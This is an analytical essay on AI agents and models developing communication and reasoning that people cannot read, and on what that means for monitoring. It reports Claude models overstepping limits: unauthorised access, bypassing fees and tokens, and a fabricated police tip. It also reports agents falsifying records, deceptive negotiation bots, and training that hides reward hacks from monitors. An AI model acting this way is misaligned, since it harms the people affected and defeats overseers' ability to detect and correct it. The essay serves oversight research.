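Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* correctly stresses that the models did not reach the internet by deciding to break out, but Anthropic also blames motivated reasoning for the incidents. When the models met evidence that the systems were real, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation, and a model that reasons this way can harm real people.

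It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as those four. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The two figures are hard to compare because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and a difficult hacking task, whereas most of the 481 million transcripts came from situations with much less opportunity for harm.

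Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes incidents that were milder and closer to ordinary work. Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form and reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. For example, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee during a researcher's statistics project.

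The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On 18 July, while the Hugging Face incident was still unexplained, Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

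According to Anthropic, Claude was apparently just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, this is closer to plain indifference than the attack on Hugging Face was. Nothing in the published account suggests that the model weighed the interests of the detectives or the victim's family and decided against them. The task called for a completed form, and their interests were not part of it. The incident also required only a form that accepted text from anyone, not an impossible task or a group of persistent agents.

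Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". They said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". The tip had gone into the website's spam, so it did not mislead any investigators.

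## Experiments on languages that AI systems develop among themselves

For about a decade, researchers have been giving AI systems tasks that require communication and studying the signals that result. In these experiments, they can change one condition at a time. The Hugging Face incident alone can't show why the agents developed a shorthand, because nobody can rerun it with longer folder names or with readers who lack the context.

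The simplest such task is a signalling game, which comes from the philosophical study of conventions. A sender sees one of three colours and sends one of three symbols, and a receiver then names a colour. Both score a point if the receiver is right. There are six ways to match symbols to colours so that the receiver is always right. If the symbols are the words "red", "green" and "blue", one of the six matches English, and in the other five at least two words name the wrong colour. All six earn the same reward, so training reinforces whichever one the pair happens to find. With 64 objects and 64 symbols, there are about 10⁸⁹ such matchings.

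Counting possibilities is a better guide here than it was for an AI's goals, at least for networks that start with no language, because neither the networks nor the reward favours any symbol over another. A language model has learned from human text, so it starts with something like English and is likely to keep using it unless something causes it to change.

A formula like the earlier one for human welfare separates the possible reasons:

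score = task success − *a* × length + *r* × readability

Readability here means how easily a person can follow the messages. A system that is indifferent to human readers has *r* = 0. If *a* is also zero, any signal that works will do, and if *a* is positive, shorter signals do better. Shorthand is abbreviated ordinary language, which an outsider can restore with enough context. A code gives symbols their meanings by convention, so an outsider needs a key or many examples. Either can develop when *r* is zero. Concealment means the sender wants some reader not to understand, which makes *r* negative for that reader. It can use ordinary words, as when two prisoners plan an escape while appearing to discuss the weather.

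### Facebook's negotiation bots

In the best-known case, described in *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook to divide five to seven books, hats and balls by talking to each other. Each agent had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole pile, so the hats might be worth a lot to one agent and nothing to the other. If the two reported different deals at the end, neither scored any points.

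The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers had them practise negotiating for points. When training adjusted both agents at once, their messages diverged from human language. The reward counted only the value of the items an agent won, with no penalty for bad grammar. If one agent used an odd phrase and the other responded in a useful way, training could make both the phrase and the response more likely.

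Lewis and colleagues prevented this in two ways. They froze one of the two agents, which had learned only from people and so responded best to something like English. They also gave the learning agent another round of imitating people after every four rounds of practice for points. Both measures in effect made *r* positive. The learning agent then averaged 7.1 points to its frozen partner's 4.2, and few of the people who negotiated with the agents seemed to realise they were talking to machines. Some drift remained. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real human sentences, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, though the researchers note that the rise may partly reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English.

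The agents also learned to deceive, sometimes pretending to want an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later concede it. They did this in readable English, so keeping the language human did not prevent deception.

News outlets reported the drift as Facebook hurriedly shutting down an AI that had invented a secret language. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the messages had become repetitive strings that worked well in the negotiation but read like nonsense, and the team changed the training because it wanted agents that could talk to people. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, spent a good deal of effort correcting the story. The team had left out a reward for using English by oversight.

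### Codes that start from nothing

Batra also worked on a more systematic study from the same month, *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017). It used two networks, a questioner and an answerer, that began without any language. The answerer sees an object that has one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four styles, which makes 64 possible objects. The questioner can't see the object but must report two of its attributes, such as colour and style. Each agent sends one symbol in each of two rounds. The pair gains 1 point if both attributes are right and loses 10 otherwise.

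The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. Random guessing would get both attributes right about 6% of the time.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right, familiar objects | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
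| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and identified the whole object. Symbol 14 followed by symbol 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. This code works perfectly for the objects it already covers but fails for new ones.

The researchers then gave the questioner 3 symbols, enough for one per attribute, and the answerer 12, enough for one per value, but the agents didn't use them that way. The questioner's first symbol stood for a pair of attributes, in either order, and its second added no information. The answerer's second symbol depended on its first for its meaning. Single symbols acquired steady meanings only when Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer to 4 symbols and erased its memory between rounds. A person could then write down the whole language in 15 entries. The questioner used Y for shape,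 X for colour and Z for style, and the answerer's 1 always meant blue in reply to a question about colour.

All three codes earned perfect scores in training, so the agents had no incentive to prefer the one that people could learn. They used it when the restrictions made the alternatives difficult. The first two codes were not attempts at secrecy, since the networks had never encountered people or human language, and the only other party in their world was the partner they were trying to inform.

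Other experiments found more structure. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) reports that agents foraging together developed codes with several language-like features, including compositionality, which means that a message's meaning is built from the meanings of its parts. In OpenAI's *learning to communicate*, two agents with simple tasks used one-word phrases, while three agents with harder tasks combined words into sentences. But OpenAI also reports that its agents frequently invented languages without the compositional traits the researchers wanted. The amount of structure seems to depend heavily on the task and the restrictions. Structure alone doesn't make a code readable, though it does shorten the key needed to read it.

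*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found that two networks communicating with each other developed an inefficient code. A speaker network had to tell a listener network which of 1,000 inputs it had received, using a message of up to 30 symbols. The most common input came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often. The networks gave the most common inputs the longest messages, whereas human languages give common words short forms, like "the" and "of". With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, compared with 2.3 for the most efficient code possible and 3.7 for common English words measured in the same way.

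The cause was a quirk of the listener. Even before training, it could tell long messages apart more easily than short ones, and length cost the speaker nothing. Chaabouni and colleagues then added a penalty to the quantity that the networks were trying to reduce:

loss = prediction error + *α* × message length

With *α* at 0.5, the average message fell to 7.2 symbols, and common inputs got shorter messages than rare ones. But fewer pairs learned to communicate, and none did in the setting where the researchers tried the strongest penalties. Without a penalty on length, the networks kept whatever code their construction made easy, so an unreadable code is not evidence that machines communicate more efficiently.

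### Translating the messages

In some experiments the agents exchange lists of numbers instead of symbols. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) called these messages "neuralese", a word writers now also use for latent reasoning inside a single model. Ordinary translation software learns from texts that exist in both languages. No such texts exist for neuralese, so Andreas and colleagues started from the idea that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation.

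Their method compares a message *z* with each candidate phrase *z*′ by calculating

*q*(*z*, *z*′) = E[KL(*β*(*z*) ‖ *β*(*z*′))]

where *β*(*z*) is the set of probabilities that a listener would give to the sender's possible situations after receiving *z*. The KL divergence here measures how far apart two sets of beliefs are. E averages over the contexts in which the messages occur, and the best translation is the phrase with the lowest *q*.

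Suppose two cars that can't see each other are approaching a junction. One sends a string of numbers that should make a listener 80% sure that the car is already crossing. If the phrase "I'm crossing" would make a listener 75% sure and "go ahead" only 10% sure, the program chooses "I'm crossing" because it has the lower score, about 0.007 compared with 1.36.

Andreas and colleagues considered judging translations by whether the listener then does the right thing, but decided against it because that can reward a false translation. In their example, one language has a separate word for each of three shapes, and another has only "few sides" and "many sides". The listener has to pull one lever for large objects and another for small ones. "Many sides" is the accurate translation of "hexagon", but "few sides" would make the listener pull the correct lever, so a translator trained only to get the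 right lever pulled would learn to say "few sides".

The method worked well in games where one player had to pick out a colour or a photograph of a bird, but much less well when pairs of agents drove simulated cars. After reading a translated message, a simulated human listener picked the sender's true situation from two options only 57% of the time, compared with 77% for messages written by people and 50% for guessing.

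Boldt and Mortensen, in *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook*, have since shown that a program can extract a phrasebook from an invented language. The simple rule-following agents they built to use the phrasebook could communicate effectively with the networks that had invented the language. This is a demanding test, because a wrong entry should make an exchange fail. But these methods need records that link messages to the circumstances behind them. Researchers have such records for a game they designed themselves, while someone investigating a real incident may have only part of them.

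### Language models under time pressure

Today's agents run on language models, so they already share English. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for testing when such agents abandon it. The main scenario involves a dangerously ill Veyru, an imaginary cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours. A stranger who can see the symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine talks to a remote doctor who knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The Veyru gets worse while they talk.

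As the agents repeated their tasks, their messages shrank, in one case from 151 characters to 5. Such short messages can be enough because five letters can distinguish almost 12 million cases, far more than two agents are likely to need once both know the possible symptoms and treatments. People could not understand the agents' languages. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe them as compositional and "morphologically productive", meaning that agents could make new words from existing parts, as English speakers do with "un-" and "-ness".

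The agents developed a code only when they were under pressure to be efficient, the models were strong, and there was a "postmortem", a stage in which they could look back on a task and agree on conventions. This result suggests ways to keep agents' communication readable, such as allowing them more time or not giving them an occasion to settle on a code. Those measures would make the agents slower, which the people running them presumably wanted to avoid.

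Agents could learn an existing language under looser conditions than they needed to invent one. New agents picked it up just from seeing it in use, and weaker models could learn a language they could not have developed. A language might therefore spread well beyond the models that could invent it.

The researchers doubt whether the result is a new language or encoded English. Telegraph companies once sold codebooks in which a single word stood for a whole commercial sentence, and nobody considered these new languages. If the agents' five characters expand into an English sentence in the same way, *GlossoGen* has shown how far language models will compress English. "Language" is the better word if the rules for combining the parts have no English counterpart. For someone supervising the agents, it matters more whether there is a key to their messages. A readable record of the postmortem could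 supply one, but without it a person would have to learn from use, as the newcomers did.

The scenario gave the agents an obvious reason to be brief and no reason to hide their messages from people, so the experiment is at most evidence of indifference to human readers. The effect on those readers could still be serious. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by three of the researchers, warns that unreadable messages make cheating and collusion harder to detect and errors harder to trace. It adds that a person can't take over from an agent in the middle of a job without understanding what the agents have already told each other.

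### Breeding languages for brevity

In *GlossoGen* the code was a side effect of the time limit. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, set out to produce one. They wanted models to reason in fewer tokens, because each token a model writes takes time and money. Their procedure resembles selective breeding:

1. Show a language model some solved problems and ask it to invent a compact symbolic language for reasoning about them. Repeat this until there are hundreds of languages.
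2. Have the model answer new problems in each language.
3. Keep the answers that are correct and short, and have the model use them to improve or combine the languages behind them.
4. Repeat for five generations.

For each new question, the same model chooses a language, or combines several if the problem is hard. The model's weights never change. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the paper's main comparison.

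| Test | Accuracy in ordinary reasoning | Tokens | Accuracy in invented languages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 91.3% | 216 | 91.6% | 91 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 89.3% | 845 | 89.4% | 206 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 46.8% | 4,572 | 45.2% | 2,038 |
| Expert-level science (GPQA) | 54.2% | 983 | 54.0% | 209 |

Pei and colleagues report that the language reduces the number of tokens the model writes by a factor of three to six overall, but by a factor of less than two and a half on the arithmetic and the hardest mathematics. These figures exclude the description of the language that the model must first read, which is 500 to 2,000 tokens long, though a system can store and reuse it.

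The paper derives a limit on how far such compression can go:

expected number of tokens ≥ *I*/*κ*

*I* is the information about the answer that the reasoning must supply to reach a given accuracy, and *κ* is the most information a single token can reveal about the answer. For a question with four equally likely answers, 90% accuracy requires about 1.37 bits. If each token reveals at most 0.01 bits, the model needs at least about 137 tokens. If a denser language raises that limit to 0.05 bits, the minimum falls to about 27. The formula does not include people's ability to read the tokens, and that ability did not affect which languages survived.

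This meets a condition of the omitted-features theorem that the signalling game did not. In the signalling game, using English would not have hurt the agents' performance, and they failed to develop it only because nothing led them to it. Here, plain English takes up to several times as many tokens, so a selection process that favours fewer tokens removes it wherever accuracy doesn't suffer. The languages still carry a good deal of human influence. Pei and colleagues say that the models had already absorbed mathematical notation and ordinary abbreviations, and that some of the languages stayed fairly close to natural language.

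In this case, the intent was the researchers' own. The plain-language summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes languages that models can read "without caring about human readability". The researchers were not trying to hide anything. Their paper identifies harder human auditing as the main risk and suggests having smaller models write a readable explanation at the end. That would help users, but only to the extent that the explanation matches the reasoning that came before it.

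### Slang in simulated towns

In the experiment that attracted the most attention, nobody asked the agents to be brief. Emergence, a company in New York, put 80 agents into eight simulated towns for 16 days. Each town had ten agents running on the same model, except for one town that mixed models. The agents could visit more than 34 locations and use more than 120 tools, and the towns had real news, New York's weather, a central bank and a reputation system. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reports how many messages the researchers could not understand.

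| Model in the town | Highest reported share of messages observers could not understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | almost 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | about 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | under 5% for almost the whole run |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | under 5% for almost the whole run |

The town that ran on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day. In the Gemini, GPT and Claude towns, the shares rose steeply within the first few days.

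Much of the vocabulary makes sense once someone explains it. GPT agents used "clean null" 863 times to mean a confirmed absence of any signal, which they treated as evidence in itself. Claude agents used "name-first" 1,065 times to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. In the mixed town, a "cold read" was a check by someone independent. One Claude agent described a document that had survived three independent reviews as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time".

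SmarterArticles uses that sentence to argue that the agents were compressing their language rather than encrypting it, since a reader who learns a few terms can recover the meaning. That seems right for the phrases people have explained, which would make them shorthand in the sense used here, though mixed with a good deal of metaphor. But even the researchers could not interpret some other phrases, such as "mouthless action-change", so the argument may not apply to every phrase.

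The mechanism also differs from the earlier experiments because Emergence was running finished models, not training them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. One agent introduced a phrase, others adopted it, and some phrases became patterns for making new ones. Baronchelli has studied this process for twenty years in simple models, groups of people and groups of language models. Agents may develop slang simply because they can see one another's messages and tend to continue in the style of what they have read.

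Mixing the models seems to have helped a little. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) reports that linguists who studied the agents found less slang and jargon where different models took part. An agent in a mixed group can't rely on the others to share its habits of expression, which might keep it closer to common English. Agents in the mixed town still used "cold read" 1,472 times.

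A second run with the same model might give a quite different percentage. Each model had only one town, and its ten agents copied one another, so a single phrase that caught on early could have changed the whole town's result. The table also doesn't measure how much slang a town invented. The Mistral town was among the easiest to read, even though an agent running on a Mistral model coined "The ledger remembers", a warning that others would hold past actions against an agent, which agents used about 5,000 times.

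Human groups would make a useful comparison, because a stranger reading the messages of a hospital ward or a trading desk would probably not understand many of them either. Downes wondered whether anyone had studied the conversations of children playing SimCity in the same way, and found only research on what such games teach. Emergence has not yet released the complete transcripts, according to SmarterArticles, so outsiders can't check how its reviewers decided that a message was incomprehensible.

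### How concealment would look different

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) described the results from the towns in much the same phrase that had been used about Facebook's bots nine years earlier. The headline of Fernández de Lis's article went further, since "to shut humans out" attributes a purpose to the agents and so implies that *r* in the formula was negative. The reported results don't require a negative *r*, because slang that spread by imitation would have baffled observers just as much if the agents had never considered them. The article also mentions episodes of deliberate deception, but the negotiation bots showed that an agent doesn't need a dialect to lie.

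An experimenter could test whether *r* is negative by changing the audience and keeping everything else the same, including limits on time and length. Some agents would learn that a person reads every message, and others that only agents do. Indifferent agents should write the same way in both cases. Agents that care whether people can follow them should write more clearly for the human reader, and agents with something to hide should write more obscurely, perhaps even if that makes their messages longer or less reliable than the task requires. A capable agent might suspect a test and behave accordingly, so finding no sign of concealment would be only moderately reassuring.

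The Hugging Face agents concealed things by falsifying records, not through their shorthand. But a code that agents adopt for speed can later hide a harmful plan. The agents would not need to invent a secret language, because people would already be unable to read the one they already used. Facebook's researchers noticed that their bots' language had drifted because the messages looked like nonsense. The dialects in Emergence's towns consist largely of English words in grammatical sentences, so a supervisor who skimmed them could easily think he had understood.

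## Reasoning and messages of current models that people cannot read

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes while working on a problem. Other agents usually don't read it, but it too can drift away from ordinary language or shrink until it leaves out most of the work. People would then lose one of their best ways of detecting indifference. At Hugging Face, the agents' written reasoning showed that they knew they had no permission. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI thinks its system for checking such reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

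### Why models usually reason in words

A language model first learns to continue human text, including many worked solutions, so its written reasoning tends to resemble a person's. Writing also helps it reason. The model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. The token then becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the text carries results from one pass to the next. If a problem takes 300 sequential steps and the model can manage 20 per pass, it needs at least 15 passes.

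In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". That may change, because training on human text is only the first stage, and a model that can do more in a single pass has less need to write out its reasoning.

### Rewards that ignore the reasoning

Developers often reward a model for a correct answer and ignore how it got there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on preserving readable reasoning, warned that more reinforcement learning of this kind could make the reasoning harder to read, because it moves training further from human data. The same weights may produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write answers that please a rater can also change its reasoning, even if no rater sees it.

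Reasoning can stay in fluent English and still become useless to a reader. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes small models trained on puzzles with outcome rewards. Given a 4×4 grid to fill with numbers, one model's entire reasoning was that the player needed to find the correct number for each cell. Its algebra was easier to check. To solve 91*a* + 101 = 2103, the model subtracted 101 from both sides and divided by 91.

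Scoring a model's reasoning during training can make the model less likely to mention its cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a small Google DeepMind training run in which the reward procedure could see the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks (tricks that earn the reward without doing the task as intended) that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. Signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run where the reward procedure could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

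In the formula for readability, *r* = 0 when the reward does not depend directly on the reasoning. If admissions of cheating lower the reward, *r* is effectively negative for those admissions, even if the developers wanted only to discourage cheating.

Pressure to keep reasoning short is a more ordinary problem, and it arises because every token takes time and money. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer written reasoning is easier to monitor, so a penalty on length can remove useful evidence along with padding. The compact languages developed by Pei and colleagues are an extreme case. Models using them stayed accurate on most tests, but the languages were developed without regard for whether people could read them.

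### Odd words and illegible passages

Some drift had already appeared in 2025. Schoen and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in ways that made little sense in standard English. The words recurred, so they looked more like a private vocabulary than random errors. Davies and Bearman mention that a later OpenAI report on misaligned agents printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because the originals were hard to read.

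Jozdien's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models. Most of them, though not Claude, sometimes produced illegible reasoning and then gave a readable answer. Their reasoning was harder to read on harder questions.

It is unclear whether the illegible parts of the reasoning help. When Jozdien made a model answer using only the legible parts, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But when a model answered the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more likely to be correct than its more legible ones.

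The extra tokens may help simply by giving the model more passes through its layers. Other researchers have found that even a row of dots can help a model with problems whose parts it can work on in parallel. Alternatively, the strange words might carry information that people can't recognise, or they might be a harmless leftover from training. Cutting out the words doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it also removes the extra passes.

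A better test for hidden meaning is to reword the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording probably carried information that an ordinary reader would miss. This works well for readable text, but nobody can reliably paraphrase a passage they don't understand.

### Harder problems with nothing written down

The most recent measurements point to a different problem, which is that models can now do much harder tasks without writing any reasoning. In one of its pre-release tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a model mathematics problems and asks for only the answers. It rates each problem by how long a strong student in mathematics competitions would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report.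 No model the institute had tested before could solve problems rated above about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately reports a similar result on a wider set of tasks. It estimates that the length of task at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The same researchers had forecast from data up to April 2026 that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

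AISI defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this matters because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

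OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. Better pretraining and some changes to a model's design improve its ability to work without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase its control over what its reasoning shows. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

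Pretraining is the hardest of these causes to avoid. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting text, consistently do more without written reasoning. This makes sense because when a textbook prints an answer straight after a question, a model can predict the answer reliably only by working it out in one pass. Developers therefore reduce the need for written reasoning when they improve the oldest and most basic objective in the field, even if nobody chooses speed over readability.

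Some evidence about how these models behave is more reassuring. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors but that its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". AISI's findings about control over written reasoning come from models that researchers had explicitly told to leave things out, and 凤凰网科技 points out that the institute gives no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

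I think the good behaviour should count as some evidence of concern for people, but less than if the reasoning were visible. Good behaviour alone is weak evidence of such concern, and a monitor gets less additional evidence from a shorter chain of thought.

### How a model can reason in vectors

When Astra writes, it still uses words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta replaced the words in a model's reasoning with continuous internal states. They called their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

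1. The model reads a question, and its last layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers.
2. An ordinary model would convert this vector into a probability for each possible next token, choose one token and use that as its next input. Coconut skips the conversion and uses the vector itself as the next input.
3. The model repeats this a set number of times. Each vector it feeds back is a "continuous thought".
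4. A marker then switches the model back to words, and it writes the rest of its reasoning or just the answer.

The advantage is that a vector can represent several options at once. Suppose a model is looking for a route from A to D and could go next to B or to C. If it writes "B" and B turns out to be a dead end, it may have trouble going back. A vector can represent both B and C, perhaps with more weight on B, and the next vector can drop B if it leads nowhere. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores several routes at the same time.

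Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages. It first learned from solutions written entirely in words, then from solutions in which continuous thoughts replaced the first written step, then the first two steps, and so on. At every stage, the training scored only the text that came after the continuous thoughts. They deliberately gave the model no credit for keeping these thoughts readable or making them resemble the sentences they replaced. They regard this as a strength, because the model might find a better way to represent the problem than human language.

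Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small, old model, with logic puzzles that required finding a path of up to six steps through a network of statements. The model became more accurate as it did more of its reasoning in vectors. When it reasoned in words, it often invented links that weren't in the puzzle or followed a path to the wrong place. They claim an advantage over written reasoning mainly on puzzles like these, which need a lot of search. On school arithmetic, they report that reasoning in vectors helped, but not that it did better than reasoning in words.

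The method also slows training, because *n* continuous thoughts take *n* + 1 passes, one after another, whereas a model can process all the words of a written solution at once. This may be one reason companies haven't switched to it.

Continuous thoughts can also be partly read. Hao and colleagues interrupted the model partway through and made it continue in words, which gave them an idea of the steps it was considering. But they used a small model and puzzles with known solutions.

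### Agents that exchange vectors

Agents can also use vectors to communicate. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a major machine learning conference in July 2026, describes teams of agents that solved problems together, with only the last agent writing any text. One version had a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Each reasoned in vectors and then passed its working memory to the next agent, which added it to its own and carried on. This memory consists of the numbers that a model stores at every layer so that it doesn't have to process earlier input again.

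The table gives the results for two small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of fairly simple multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Tokens, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Tokens, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 95.4% | 724 | 95.6% | 656 |
| Four agents exchanging text | 96.4% | 2,420 | 99.1% | 2,085 |
| Four agents exchanging vectors | 98.6% | 581 | 98.8% | 490 |

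Across nine tests, exchanging vectors was 4 to 4.3 times as fast as exchanging text. It cut the number of tokens by 70.8% to 83.7% and raised accuracy by up to 14.6%. In the table, however, the smaller model gained only 2.2 points, and the larger model did very slightly worse with vectors than with text. The number of tokens fell partly because three of the four agents are designed to write nothing. The speed is more impressive, particularly because the method requires no extra training.

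Zou and colleagues also calculate how much information a vector could hold in theory. If a vector consists of 4,096 numbers, each with three distinguishable values, it has 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states, as many as there are sequences of 377 tokens from a vocabulary of about 152,000. This matches their estimate that reasoning in vectors could be about 377 times as efficient as text for Qwen3-8B. The fourfold gain in speed is much smaller, so the calculation describes how much a vector could hold, not how much these agents stored in it.

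*When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) identifies a drawback of agents sending each other their whole working memory instead of text. Text loses some of the information inside an agent, but it is far smaller. For example, a model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, has to send about 147 kilobytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the same token as text. Researchers are working on ways to compress the memory, and if they succeed, one of the practical reasons for agents to keep using words will weaken.

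### What frontier models do, and Microsoft's draft rule

Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a frontier model that uses latent reasoning in place of text. The closest evidence is a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a model that passes its internal values through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Such a model would still produce a chain of thought but would depend on it less. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the report. If it is true, it would help explain the jump in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, though better pretraining could also explain part of the jump.

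Developers have a commercial reason to make reasoning even less readable, because having to reason in words limits models, and each developer may hesitate to accept that limit if its competitors don't. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. He also co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's monitorability but still released the model.

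Microsoft has proposed a stricter approach. Its draft code of conduct forbids its models to use neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems, according to *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026). Brad Smith, the company's president, warned in December 2026 that agents were already talking to each other in a language of their own. Scribner notes that Smith did not say which agents or how common this was, and that researchers have seen neuralese only in controlled experiments.

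Smith's warning covers both shorthand or slang and the exchange of vectors, which are easier to judge separately. Agents can start using shorthand or slang by themselves, as *GlossoGen* and the simulated towns showed, because they need only a place to write. To exchange vectors, they need a channel into each other's internal numbers, which somebody normally has to build. A ban on neuralese is therefore fairly practical, since it applies to a decision that engineers make. It would do little about slang, or about a model that writes plain English but does most of its thinking before the first word. In early 2026, some agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, proposed private languages, but they did so in posts that people could read and may have prompted.

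### Traits that pass through unrelated data

One model can also influence another through text that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared only when teacher and student were built on the same underlying model.

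A person reading the numbers would find nothing wrong with them, because they contain no message. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, and a student with similar weights picks up the preference while learning to produce the same numbers. The teacher doesn't have to intend this, so it is more like a side effect than a secret language. If a dangerous trait could spread this way, filtering the training data for suspicious content would not be enough to stop it.

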